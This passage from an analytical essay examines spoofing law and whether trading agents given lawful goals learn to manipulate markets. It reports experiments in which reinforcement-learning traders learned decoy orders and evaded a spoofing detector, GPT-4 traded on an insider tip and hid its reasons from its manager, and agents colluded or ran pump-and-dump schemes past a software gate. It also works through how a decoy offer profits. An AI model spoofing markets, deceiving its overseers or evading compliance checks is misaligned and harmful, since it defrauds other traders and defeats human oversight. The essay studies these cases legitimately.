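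The traders replied that they had not lied, because their bids and offers were open to anyone, and whoever accepted one would have got the stated quantity at the stated price. Judge Flaum, writing for the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Chanu* (2022), rejected this argument. The court accepted that placing an order is not a promise never to cancel it, but said that an order signals an intent to buy or sell, so a trader who has already decided to cancel is telling a half-truth (passage reproduced in RRBDLaw's *Securities Industry Commentator*). A year later, the same court upheld the convictions of two more traders in *United States v. Bases* (2023). According to Justia's summary, the court started from the premise that the market assumes every order comes with an "intent to transact".

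Defense lawyers thought this stretched fraud too far. In *Vorley Wire Fraud Ruling Inconsistent with Precedent and the Commodity Exchange Act*, the law firm Paul Hastings objected that an earlier ruling in the case found fraud where the traders had made no false statement and had no duty to disclose their plans. The firm argued that this reading would make the CFTC's own manipulation rules nearly redundant. Vorley's lawyers told the Supreme Court that three other appeals courts disagreed with the Seventh Circuit about implied misrepresentations (Burlingame, Mazur and colleagues, 2022, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The Court declined to hear the case, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Supreme Court Rejects Appeals by Ex-Deutsche Bank Traders Convicted of 'Spoofing'*. According to the Justice Department, each trader's sentence was a year and a day.

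### The JPMorgan traders

Michael Nowak ran JPMorgan's precious metals desk, and Gregg Smith sat beside him in New York. Christian Trunz, a colleague who had pleaded guilty, told their jury that spoofing was "an open strategy on the desk" (Fortune, *Former JPMorgan trader reveals how his mentor taught him to place and cancel bogus trades*, 2022).

In August 2025 the Seventh Circuit upheld both convictions in *United States v. Gregg Smith*. Judge Kirsch (2025) noted that the traders hardly disputed the pattern of their orders. They placed an order they wanted filled, often showing only a small part of it, and a large, fully visible order on the other side of the market. Once the wanted order filled, they cancelled the large one. They argued that this showed at most a conditional intent to cancel, meaning that they would withdraw the large order if the other order filled but might have traded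 it otherwise.

The trial judge told the jury that spoofing requires an unconditional purpose to cancel, and the jury still convicted. Kirsch considered the word "unconditional" redundant, because someone willing to trade under some condition lacks the forbidden intent. It was no defense that the trader waited to cancel until the order he wanted had filled, since "that's the whole point of spoofing".

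Much of the evidence came from the defendants' former colleagues. Three who admitted spoofing said Smith did it too, and one had seen Smith throw a pair of glasses at the screen when somebody filled a spoof order. Before a compliance review, Nowak coached Trunz: "Remember, every order we placed, we intended to trade." A finance expert found no economically rational reason for the pattern if the traders had wanted the large orders to fill. Even so, the jury reported a deadlock after a week. It acquitted Nowak and Smith of conspiracy and their co-defendant Jeffrey Ruffo, a salesman, of all charges.

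Christopher Jordan, another former JPMorgan trader, was tried separately. He admitted to the FBI that he had placed orders to mislead the market but said it had not seemed wrong. The trial judge kept the second statement from the jury, and the appeals court upheld that decision because ignorance of the law is no defense to wire fraud. For the same reason, a client who knowingly had an agent place decoy orders could not defend against a wire fraud charge by saying that the word "spoofing" was unfamiliar.

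All three also argued that the people they traded with had received exactly the contracts they paid for. Several appeals courts used to accept this kind of argument. The Supreme Court ended that defense in *Kousisis v. United States* in 2025, holding that using a material falsehood to get someone into a deal can be fraud even without an economic loss. The fraud theory of spoofing is therefore stronger than when Vorley and Chanu appealed. The CFTC's own lawsuit against Nowak and Smith ended in December 2025. Smith must pay $200,000 and accept a permanent court order against spoofing, according to FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end*.

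### Spoofing in shares

The SEC has no spoofing statute to enforce, so it uses the manipulation provisions in sections 9(a)(2) and 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. In a 2019 civil case, a New York jury found the trading firm Avalon FA and two people behind it liable for layering US stocks. Kirsch compared spoofing in futures to securities fraud, because both deceive people through the market price instead of lying to them directly.

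These broader rules may not make an agent's client much easier to hold liable, even though most courts accept recklessness under section 10(b). A spoof order misleads people only because whoever placed it intends not to trade. If nobody had that intent, it is hard to say what was false about the order. Recklessness could cover a client who ignored signs that the agent was placing decoys, but prosecutors would first have to show that the orders were decoys. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) quotes Joe Hall, a partner at the firm, who also sees agentic AI as a direct threat to a doctrine built around intent.

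English civil law avoids most of this. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Da Vinci Invest* (2015), the High Court in London imposed penalties totaling £7.57 million on two firms and three traders for layering shares. The traders had placed large orders on one side of the book, traded on the other side at the better price, and then cancelled the large orders. The court applied the same kind of objective test as in *Winterflood*, so the regulator did not have to prove that the traders intended to cancel, although evidence of deliberate deception could still affect the size of a fine.

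### How prosecutors proved intent

In the American trials, the clearest numerical evidence was the difference between the orders traders wanted filled and those they placed on the other side of the market.

| Trader | Wanted orders filled | Opposite orders filled |
|---|---|---|
| Coscia, on CME | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Vorley and Chanu | about 90% | 0.2% |
| Smith | 79.11% | 0.18% |
| Nowak | 90.11% | 0.22% |

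(Coscia's figures count orders, and the others count contracts. Smith's and Nowak's come from 100 trading episodes that the prosecution's expert examined.)

These ratios are more informative than a high cancellation rate. An agent that cancels and replaces its bids to follow the price does so on the side where it is trying to trade, whereas a spoofer cancels mostly on the opposite side.

None of these convictions rested on ratios alone, and one prosecution from the same period failed. In April 2018 a Connecticut jury acquitted André Flotron, a former precious metals trader at the Swiss bank UBS. *Anti-Spoofing Enforcement 2018 Year in Review* (2019) counted this as the second federal spoofing case to reach a criminal trial, after Coscia's. The jury gave no reasons, and the charge before it was conspiracy, which also requires an agreement with somebody else, so jurors may still have doubted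 that Flotron's orders were genuine. But Flotron had traded by hand, so prosecutors had nothing like Coscia's program, which contained written rules for avoiding trades.

An autonomous trading agent would leave order data as complete as a human trader's, including which side each order was on and how soon the agent cancelled it after buying, but other evidence would be thinner. The developer's standing instructions and the client's request exist in writing, but they probably contain nothing like Coscia's request for a decoy. *Artificial Intent* (Starkweather and Nelken, 2019) contrasted Coscia's "if this, then that" rules with neural networks, whose designers may be unable to explain a given output. A developer called as a witness could describe what the agent was for, but perhaps not why it offered 10,000 shares at one o'clock.

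Prosecutors would also have no colleagues at the next desk or broken glasses to use as evidence. The closest substitute would be whatever the agent wrote while it worked. A log entry proposing a large offer "to bring the price down", with a plan to cancel it later, would be about as damaging as Park's testimony, although a court would still have to decide whose intent it proved. Such an entry might not exist, or the broker might not have it if the customer used an outside agent.

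The number of orders also affects how easily spoofing can be proved. Coscia's programs placed hundreds of thousands of large orders, while one retail customer's agent might produce three or four suspicious episodes in a year. The CFTC's position is that one order can be a violation, but one order may still not be persuasive evidence. A pattern might become visible only when someone compared many accounts using the same model, which the broker or the model maker could do more easily than any client. Even then, the pattern would show how the model tends to trade, not what any particular client wanted.

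### Ten thousand shares at $10.03

At one o'clock, the agent in the example offers 10,000 of the client's existing shares at $10.03, behind 2,000 shares already on offer at that price or better. Other traders react to the extra supply, and the market falls by two cents. Over the next hour, the agent buys its 20,000 shares at an average of $9.98 instead of $10.00, then cancels the offer.

The $400 saving (20,000 × $0.02) comes from the people who sold to the agent. It is only 0.2% of the purchase, but its small size would not make the conduct lawful. One of the firms that testified against Coscia had lost $480.

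The agent could have had one legitimate reason to offer shares for sale when the client had asked it to buy. If it sold 10,000 shares at $10.03 and bought them back at $10.00, the client would gain $300, which would help with buying "as cheaply as possible". It would then make sense to cancel the offer once the agent had all 20,000 shares, since any later sale would leave the client short of the target.

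The agent's handling of the offer would help show whether that was the plan. A trader who hoped to sell would probably lower the offer as the market fell and would welcome a partial fill. If the agent left the offer at $10.03 while the market moved away, or withdrew it as soon as somebody bought 500 shares, it was making little effort to sell. One afternoon like this proves little, but the innocent explanation would be hard to believe after ten afternoons on which the bids filled and the offers never did.

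Suppose the client had also told the agent to sell 10,000 shares if anyone would pay $10.03. The agent makes the same offer, the price again falls by two cents, and the client again saves $400. This time the agent leaves the offer in place after it finishes buying. At 2:15 the company announces a large new contract, and a few seconds later the agent cancels because the shares now look cheap at $10.03. Flaum lists breaking news among the legitimate reasons for cancelling. The agent was ready to sell when it placed the order, so this is not spoofing, even though the offer helped the client buy more cheaply.

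But the news explains only why the agent cancelled the offer. If the agent had placed it at one o'clock to push the price down, intending from the start to cancel it, the announcement at 2:15 would not excuse the offer, because other traders had already sold at the lower price. An investigator would therefore compare the time of the cancellation with the times of the announcement and the agent's last purchase, and check what the agent did with similar offers on days without news.

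## Whether agents given lawful goals end up manipulating

Michael Coscia asked a programmer for decoy orders, and Athena's staff designed their closing trades, but the client in the example asked only for cheap shares. Researchers have used simulated markets to test whether two quite different kinds of software would place decoy sell orders when given a goal like that.

There is fairly good evidence that trading agents trained by reward can learn to manipulate a simulated market. These agents try many orders in the simulation and repeat whatever earns the most. The evidence is thin for language models given written instructions, which have already learned from their training text that spoofing exists and is illegal. This is unfortunate, because these are the agents brokerage customers now use.

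### How profit rewards a false display

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it a numerical reward after each action. In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, the program estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring:

value of an action = reward now + γ × value of the situation it leads to

Here γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1, so rewards count for a little less the later they come.

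Suppose a developer trains a program to buy the stock in the example and rewards it with one point for every dollar it saves. Offering 10,000 shares at $10.03 earns no points at that moment. But if the market then falls by two cents and the program buys its 20,000 shares for $400 less, the situation after the offer is worth 400 points. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the offer is worth 396. Once the program has tried both, it will make the offer rather than do nothing. It can learn this without any concept of a decoy, and the reward does not penalize misleading people.

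The estimate would be lower if buyers often took the offer and the program had to replace the shares at a higher price, and zero if nobody reacted to the offer. The results of every experiment of this kind therefore depend on the researcher's assumptions about how prices respond to orders.

### A program that learned to spoof

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, simulated a market with 1,010 traders. A thousand of them traded on their own estimates of the stock's value and ignored the order book. The other ten were high-frequency traders that used it to predict the next price move.

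Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It bought shares, placed bids just below the best bid, and kept moving them so they stayed visible without filling. Once other traders had pushed the price up, it sold the shares and cancelled the bids. Byrd used this program's orders to train a recognizer, a neural network that takes a sequence of 20 actions by a trader and scores from 0 to 1 how closely they resemble spoofing.

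Byrd then replaced the spoofer with Q-learning programs rewarded for trading profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. One could only buy immediately, sell, or wait, while another could also place bids below the market and cancel them. Byrd trained each program for ten simulated days before measuring its results.

| Program | Average daily profit | Spoofing score | Average daily loss of each order-book trader |
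|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Learner without bids or cancellations | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Learner with bids and cancellations | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Same, with its reward cut for spoofing | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Same, steered away from suspicious actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

(The last column leaves out the fastest of the ten order-book traders, which fared better than the rest.)

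The learner that could place and cancel bids earned about 150 times as much as the one that could not. Its spoofing score was close to the 0.842 of a program with fixed spoofing rules. Nobody had shown it how to spoof, but its available actions made spoofing easy to find because one placed a bid slightly below the market and another cancelled every open order. On rare days it lost enormous sums, probably because other traders had filled its decoy bids.

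The last two rows show the results after Byrd added the recognizer to the training. In one version, the recognizer's score reduced the reward, so a $1,000 profit from a sequence scoring 0.9 counted as $100. In the other, the program became less likely to choose an action that would make its recent history look like spoofing. Both versions brought the score close to zero and kept about a third of the profit.

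Byrd's conclusion that these programs learned to trade profitably without spoofing may be too generous. They still earned around 40 times as much as the honest program, and the order-book traders still lost about $84,000 a day each, compared with less than $2,000 when the honest program was trading. One explanation is that the programs found a milder way to mislead the same traders, which the recognizer missed because it was trained only on variations of a single strategy. Byrd defines spoofing as a high score from the recognizer, and acknowledges that the method can only discourage what the recognizer detects.

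The result also depends on the ten traders that read the order book. They were the spoofer's main victims, and without them a false bid would have had almost no effect.

### Whether real order books would reward it

*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) used Nasdaq data to examine whether real markets create the same incentive to manipulate. It worked out the best strategy for a market-maker's algorithm in a mathematical model, rather than relying on one training run, so the result should hold for any learning method good enough to find that strategy.

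At each step, the algorithm can place a small or a large limit order, trade immediately, or do nothing. None of these actions is manipulative on its own, because spoofing consists of a sequence of actions, such as a large buy order followed by an order to sell. The algorithm's reward is the change in its wealth minus α × q², where q is the number of units it holds and α measures the market-maker's aversion to the risk of holding them.

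The model measures the tilt of the order book with a simple ratio:

tilt = (shares bid for − shares offered) / (shares bid for + shares offered)

Only the best bid and the best offer count. Above one third, the book is buy-heavy, and below minus one third it is sell-heavy. In the example at noon, 900 shares are bid for at $10.00 and 800 are on offer at $10.02, a tilt of 0.06. Adding 15,000 shares to the best offer would change it to −0.89. (The same shares at $10.04 would not affect this measure, though traders who look deeper into the book would see them.)

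On Nasdaq in April 2023, the speed at which orders filled varied with the tilt. A bid for Cisco shares at the best price had an 18.5% chance of filling within five seconds when the book was sell-heavy, and a 10.3% chance when it was balanced. For Microsoft the difference was much smaller, 61.0% against 57.4%. In all six stocks they examined, Cartea and colleagues found a range of α for which the algorithm would learn to spoof. A market-maker strongly averse to holding shares would not learn to, because the decoy might fill. The incentive to spoof also shrinks as the gap between the best bid and the best offer narrows.

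The basic model assumes that a large order always tips the book by the next step. Cartea and colleagues relaxed this assumption, and the result held as long as the order made a tilt noticeably more likely. The model also assumes that traders react to a false tilt as they do to a genuine one, which is harder to accept. Presumably most sell-heavy books in the data were sell-heavy because people wanted to sell, and they would have gone on selling whatever the book displayed. A decoy's true effect could therefore be much smaller than the difference in fill rates. However, Cartea and colleagues cite a Dutch regulator's survey of algorithmic trading firms, which found that the tilt of the book is one of the main signals the firms' algorithms use.

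*Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, a thesis by García Arenas (2025), contains a later version of the model. The algorithm sometimes does better if its large order fills, because it can quickly resell what it bought. García Arenas uses the word "spoofing" only when the algorithm's expected reward is higher if the order does not fill. For this kind of algorithm, a researcher can calculate and compare the expected rewards with and without a fill, which is about as close as anyone has come to measuring an intent to cancel. García Arenas also acknowledges that other traders might adapt to the algorithm, which would change the fill rates it depends on.

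### Making money from real trades

The learning algorithms discussed so far profited from orders that mostly did not trade. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) instead studied an algorithm whose trades were all real. It could buy and sell over 21 steps but had to start and finish with no shares, so any expected profit could come only from its own effect on the price.

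Tsaknaki and colleagues assumed that a trade of size v permanently moves the price in proportion to v^0.1. Cutting a purchase to a tenth of its size then reduces its lasting effect on the price by only about a fifth, but it reduces the extra cost per share of trading quickly by nine tenths. A trader can exploit this by buying a little at each of the first 20 steps, raising the price each time, and selling everything at the last step. After 500 practice rounds, the algorithm had settled on this pattern without access to the formula.

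Economists call any such round trip "price manipulation", whatever the trader intended. Under the *Phillips* instruction, it would matter that the trader had no other reason for buying.

Whether the strategy pays depends on how much the price moves for unrelated reasons. With volatility estimated from Microsoft's shares, no method made a reliable profit in 1,000 test runs, not even the two that used the true formula. With volatility at less than a fifth of that level, the learning algorithm made a small but statistically significant profit. A conventional method that tried to estimate the formula from 500 simulated orders lost money. (The paper also credits two other methods with significant profits at this level, but its own results table does not bear that out.)

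As written, the reward in the main runs also pays the algorithm for buying shares at each step, when it should charge for them. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the algorithm sold first and bought back at the end. Both this pattern and the one in the main runs can exploit the assumed formula, but the reward evidently played some part in which one the algorithm learned. So the experiment supports the fairly modest claim that a learning algorithm can find the weakness from limited data if small trades have outsized effects and the market is unusually calm.

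### When several algorithms learn together

Cartea and colleagues also modeled two market-makers that used learning algorithms and found that the algorithms could learn to take advantage of each other's decoys. A more familiar worry is tacit collusion, in which competitors keep profits high by competing less aggressively, without agreeing to. This is mainly a problem for competition law, because traders who do it are not displaying false orders.

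The economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied this among Q-learning traders with private information about an asset's value. Such traders all benefit if they all keep their orders small, since large orders move the price against all of them. But each could earn more by placing larger orders while the others held back, so a true cartel needs a way to punish cheats.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether trading programs punish a rival for competing harder. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for a single period, and compared its rival's behavior in the two versions. Programs using Q-learning had moved 86% of the way from competition to a full cartel, and an investigator who saw only their profits might have suspected a conspiracy. Yet the rival did not react to the aggressive trading, which was profitable.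 The programs had held back because of a flaw in how they learned, which Dou, Goldstein and Ji had already identified. Random price movements made some aggressive orders look bad, and the programs stopped trying them. A different learning method removed the effect.

### Language models with written instructions

The agent in the example is a language model, and it learns differently. Its maker finished training it before the client gave any instructions, and it gets no reward for filling an order cheaply. It could still come up with a decoy order by reasoning from what it has read about markets. It could also record in its memory that bids filled faster after it had shown a large offer, and read that note the next day. If a developer trained it further on execution costs, it would have much the same incentive as Byrd's learners.

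Tran and Yu's experiments give some idea of what that further training might do. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices against various rivals. The models learned what those rivals rewarded, "but only what they readily try". Against a rival that kept undercutting them, a price war would have been profitable, but the models almost never started one and so never learned this. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the models learned them, though mostly only for the situations in which they had been forced. By analogy, a model that almost never places a decoy may never learn that decoys are profitable, whereas a Q-learner tries every action available to it. This is some reason for optimism about language models, but the trained models were tiny by 2026 standards, and none of them traded on an order book, so they had no opportunity to spoof.

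Tran and Yu also described the trading game to language models that had not been trained on it and told them to maximize their total profit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 traded at close to the competitive level. This is mildly reassuring about collusion, but the game could not test for spoofing because traders could not display an order and then cancel it.

The best-known experiment on a language model breaking market rules is in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), which gave GPT-4 the job of trading stocks for a simulated company. Its manager told it that the company was doing badly and needed better results. It then received a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it often bought the shares anyway and usually hid the real reason when it reported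 to the manager. Nobody had instructed it to break the rule or to lie.

GPT-4's insider trading was a different offense from manipulation because its orders did not give a false picture of supply or demand. It is still relevant to the example because the model broke a rule it knew about while pursuing an ordinary business goal. But the researchers designed the situation to put the model under pressure, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so its behavior is a poor guide to how often an agent would do this in 2026.

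*ReguSim* (2026) tests more directly whether language-model agents apply financial compliance rules, including when they have an incentive not to. The agents failed some of the tasks. But the records were synthetic and the authors wrote the rules themselves, and they caution that the failures show only how the agents performed on those tasks, not misconduct in any market.

An agent may be as likely to manipulate a market through messages as through orders. In a pump-and-dump scheme, someone buys an asset, promotes it, and sells to the people who believed the promotion. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) built such a scheme into a simulated market of agents with assigned roles. A software gate intervened most strongly against suspected pump-and-dumps, but it let through most of the events the researchers categorized and had no control over what the agents wrote to each other. Because the researchers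 supplied the scheme, the experiment is better evidence about controls than about what agents would devise on their own.

In Byrd's *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), a trading program that learned by reward also controlled a language model, which wrote social media posts for other simulated traders to read. The program learned to increase its profit by adjusting the sentiment of the posts. Although the language model wrote them, the pressure to mislead came from the reward, as in Byrd's earlier experiment.

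### Evidence from real markets

There seems to be no published case of an agent with a lawful goal working out for itself how to manipulate a real market. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, write that agentic AI "even leads to criminal behaviors like price collusion" and market manipulation in finance. The experiments described here support the claim about manipulation only for simulated markets and mathematical models.

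The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no agent given a lawful goal has manipulated a market. Public order data is anonymous, so an outside researcher cannot tell whether the trader who cancelled a large sell order had just been buying. Even *TradeGauntlet* (2026), which uses Nasdaq data to fit how its simulated market responds, has no outside record of which orders were manipulative. An exchange or broker can connect the orders, but without the client's instruction it cannot tell whether the agent invented a decoy or the client requested it.

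Consumer agents are also new. The typical account is probably too small to noticeably change the balance of buy and sell orders in a heavily traded stock, so an agent that placed decoy orders there would gain little or nothing.

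## Whether a software agent can have the intent the law requires

Suppose that nobody asked for the agent's offer of 10,000 shares at $10.03, which it cancelled after buying 20,000 shares more cheaply. The client never saw the offer, and the developer had told the agent to obey the law. Several American lawyers worry that a prosecutor would have nobody to charge. Their argument goes like this:

1. Some offenses, including spoofing, require a purpose.
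2. In law, only people have purposes.
3. An agent can manipulate a market although no person meant it to.
4. In that case, nobody has committed the offense.

In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (2025), Peterson and Nolette, lawyers at Wiley Rein, imagine a startup that trains a trading agent to maximize returns and programs it not to break federal securities law. But the agent's training material includes a version of the US Code from before the 2010 ban on spoofing, so the agent treats spoofing as legal and does it on a large scale. Peterson and Nolette think the startup's staff were at worst negligent, which is not enough for a felony conviction. Charging the company would be difficult too, because a company's criminal intent has to come from particular employees.

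The outdated Code is irrelevant. Vorley and Chanu went to prison for wire fraud over spoofing that mostly happened before the ban, so the agent would have been wrong about the older law too. An agent with the current Code might also spoof, and the staff might know just as little about it.

Other lawyers describe the law as unsettled. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, says it is unclear "who, if anyone, holds" the required mental state when an agent makes the decisions. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing rules apply to AI, but did not explain how the intent requirements would work. Joe Hall of Davis Polk called one article on the subject "The vanishing defendant", because securities law depends on attributing conduct to people and assessing "their intent and control". Davis Polk reports that Hall wants Congress to act promptly instead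 of leaving regulators to proceed by trial and error, as they did with crypto.

### Offenses defined by a purpose

Many rules do not require a purpose, although some offenses do. The argument that the law has a gap is therefore weak when a European regulator applies Article 12 or when an American firm is accused of poor supervision.

Where the law requires a purpose, though, spoofing is a harder case than most crimes, because the actor's state of mind decides whether there was a crime at all, whereas in a killing it decides how serious the crime is. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, takes from the lawyer Yavar Bathaee the term "basis" intent for offenses like this, which depend on the actor's reasons. If there was no reason behind the offer at $10.03, it was not a spoof order, and a careless client or developer cannot have been reckless about one.

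### Whether only people have purposes

The weakest premise is probably that only people have purposes. Taken literally, it would make some existing rules absurd. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Rule 575, which Starkweather and Nelken reprint, requires traders to enter every order "for the purpose of executing bona fide transactions". If orders chosen by software had no purpose, all of them would break this rule, even ordinary bids.

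A defender of the premise can reply that the purpose behind the orders is the client's. This works for the bids, because the client wants shares, but not for the offer, because the client never wanted to sell. On a futures exchange, the reply would therefore justify the agent's bids, but its decoy offers would still breach the exchange's rule, though not necessarily the criminal law.

Peterson and Nolette's second argument, also from Bathaee, is that even if the law treated software as having intent, that intent would be "mostly opaque", since nobody can trace how a complex model reached its decision. But courts can't observe human intent either. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a murder jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent, and that they had to judge by what he did and said. Software is in one respect easier to examine than a person, because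 a developer that has kept the right data can put the same model back in the same situation, change one fact, and see whether it acts differently.

Even if prosecutors showed that the software had a purpose, they could not charge it, because software is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime. The client cannot be its accomplice either because, as Ashton explains, an accomplice's guilt depends on somebody else's crime.

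It could, however, help show that the offer was a decoy. A court could then ask what the people involved knew about the agent's decoys. Under Rule 10b-5 or Rule 180.1, the agent's purpose might make the offer deceptive while a person's recklessness supplied the guilty state of mind. Courts have not yet had to decide whether an agent's purpose and a person's state of mind can be combined in this way to make one offense. The approach would probably fail under the futures spoofing ban, which does not cover recklessness.

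### Intent as a reason for acting

A court would need a definition of intent that does not mention consciousness to find a purpose in software. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes one based on the actor's choices. Roughly, an actor intends a result if they would have acted differently had their action not affected that result.

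In the formal version, an actor who does *a* intends to affect an outcome O if O belongs to some set of outcomes S for which

E[u(a)] ≤ max E[u(a′, with S as it would have been under a)]

and no smaller part of S meets the same condition. Here u measures how good the result is for the actor, and E is the average over everything the actor thinks might happen, weighted by probability. The maximum is over a′, the alternatives to which one compares the action.

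Under this definition, an outcome was a reason for the actor's choice if some other action would have been at least as good as the chosen one had the outcome been guaranteed. The condition about smaller sets excludes side effects. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill a cousin, Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but Sibella's fate makes no difference to his decision. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

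### An offer worth $225

To apply this to the agent, assume that the offer at $10.03 has a 60% chance of lowering the price enough to save $400. It also has a 5% chance of filling. A fill would cost $300, because it would probably come from a buyer strong enough to push the price up, and the agent would have to replace the 10,000 shares at about $10.06. The offer is then worth

0.60 × $400 − 0.05 × $300 = $240 − $15 = $225

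If nobody reacted to the offer, the $240 would disappear, the offer would be worth minus $15, and an agent trying to save money would not make it. The formal definition gives the same result. In the table, the agent makes no offer but gets some of the offer's effects for free.

| Effects the agent gets without making the offer | Value to the agent | At least $225? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | No |
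| The chance of a lower price | $240 | Yes |
| The chance of a fill | −$15 | No |
| Both | $225 | Yes, but the price alone is enough |

So the agent made the offer only to move the price, not to make a sale. This is also close to the question in *Phillips*, whether the trader would have traded that way without the intent to mislead. The exact odds do not matter much. Even with a 10% chance of lowering the price, the offer would be worth $25, for the same reason. Ashton compares this to an assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is unlikely, but who still intends to kill.

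The agent's expectations about a fill matter much more. Suppose it thinks it could sell at $10.03 and buy the shares back at $10.00, so that a fill would gain $300 rather than lose $300. The offer is then worth $255, and would still be worth $15 if nobody reacted. Under the formal definition, the agent intends both the lower price and the sale, because neither alone accounts for the whole $255. But the *Phillips* instruction might excuse the offer, because the agent would have made it for the $15 alone.

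Under the instruction, $15 of honest motive could excuse $240 of dishonest motive only if the trader had been willing to trade in the same manner for the honest reason. The size of the display would still need explaining, because displaying all 10,000 shares drives buyers away, and an agent that only wanted to sell would have done better to show a few hundred at a time.

### Moving the price and misleading people

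The fraud-based rules require an intent to deceive, and an intent to move the price is not enough by itself. But if the price falls because other traders wrongly conclude that a large holder is selling, the agent saves money by means of their mistake. Ashton argues that anyone who intends an end also intends the steps necessary to reach it, and English courts agree. An English court convicted a man who had bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, because corrupting the mayor was a step in his plan.

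A defense expert could instead argue that the other traders' programs respond mechanically to the balance of orders in the book, and that any false belief about a large seller is a by-product. The agent would then intend the price change without intending to mislead anyone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that their results depend on which variables the analyst includes, so two experts could apply the definition correctly and disagree. A judge who followed the *Chanu* ruling would probably side with the prosecution, because under that ruling the order itself carries the false message, and it should not matter much whether a person or a program reads it.

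The people who sold to the agent lost $400, but their loss was not its aim. The agent would have met its goal equally well if the money had come from somewhere else. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds a definition of intent that covers side effects the actor knows will follow. The standard legal example is a person who bombs an aircraft to collect insurance on it, knowing that the passengers will die. English law can treat such deaths as intended.

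That wider idea of intent would suit market manipulation poorly, because every large buyer knows that their buying will raise the price. Ashton's definition of direct intent has a similar weakness. It counts a result as intended if the actor foresaw it and could have done something less likely to cause it, even without evidence that the actor wanted it. Ashton defends this with the example of someone who aims a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. Inferring intent works there because people rarely have an innocent reason to do that, whereas most people who buy a lot of shares do have an innocent reason.

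*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) corrects a different fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which identifies the intended result as the best one the actor considers possible, even if the actor can't bring it about. Suppose the agent's offer lowers the share price by two cents, but there was also a small chance that bad news would lower it by 50 cents that afternoon. The 50-cent fall is the best result a buyer could hope for, so under their definition the agent made its offer intending to cause that fall, and did not intend the two-cent fall. Under the definition in Ward and colleagues, an actor can intend only results that it believes its own choice causes. The agent could therefore intend the two-cent fall, but not a fall caused by bad news.

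### Intent to cancel

If the client were trading futures, prosecutors using the spoofing ban would instead have to prove that the agent placed the offer intending to cancel it. The $225 calculation shows that the agent did not want the offer to fill, but that does not prove it planned to cancel. An agent that hopes an offer won't fill, but intends to leave it in the order book until the market closes, may be guilty of manipulation without having broken the spoofing ban.

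The same method applies to the cancellation, with one more assumption. Suppose leaving the offer in place until four o'clock would raise the chance of a fill from 5% to 20%, and the expected cost from $15 to $60.

- Making the offer and cancelling it after the purchase is worth $225.
- Making the offer and leaving it is worth $180.
- Leaving it, but with the lower risk of a fill for free, is worth $225.

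Once the extra risk is gone, the agent gains nothing by cancelling. It therefore cancels to avoid a fill.

This explains the cancellation at two o'clock, but the ban concerns what the trader intended when placing the order at one o'clock. A human spoofer already plans to cancel at that point, whereas an agent built on a language model chooses one step at a time and may not have decided anything about the next hour. Ashton argues that an actor intends a future act only if committed to it, and suggests that software that has stopped learning arguably is committed, because it will respond to each situation in a fixed way. That describes Coscia's programs well but a language model less well, since the same model can respond differently to the same situation and its notes change during the day.

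An investigator could get some idea of the agent's commitment by restarting the agent many times from the moment after it placed the offer. If it cancelled in 95 of 100 runs, cancellation was at least likely. But many honest orders are also likely to be cancelled, so the investigator would still have to look at what prompted each cancellation.

The defense might respond that the agent had only a conditional plan, since everything it does depends on the state of the market. American courts have not been very receptive to this argument. Ashton describes *Holloway v. United States*, in which a carjacker claimed he had no real intent to kill because he meant to kill only drivers who refused to hand over their keys. The Supreme Court rejected the defense. The Seventh Circuit took a similar view of the JPMorgan traders.

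### Testing a real model

The dollar figures assume an agent that weighs every outcome correctly, and no language model does quite that. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a version of their definition based on behavior alone. The tester makes sure the supposed aim will be achieved anyway and watches whether the software changes its behavior. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with the definition based on reasons if the software always adapts optimally and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so.

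In one test, a user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not attempt self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that it gave the first answer in order to get the user to call for help.

Another trial shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence revealed what the text was about, or made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm.

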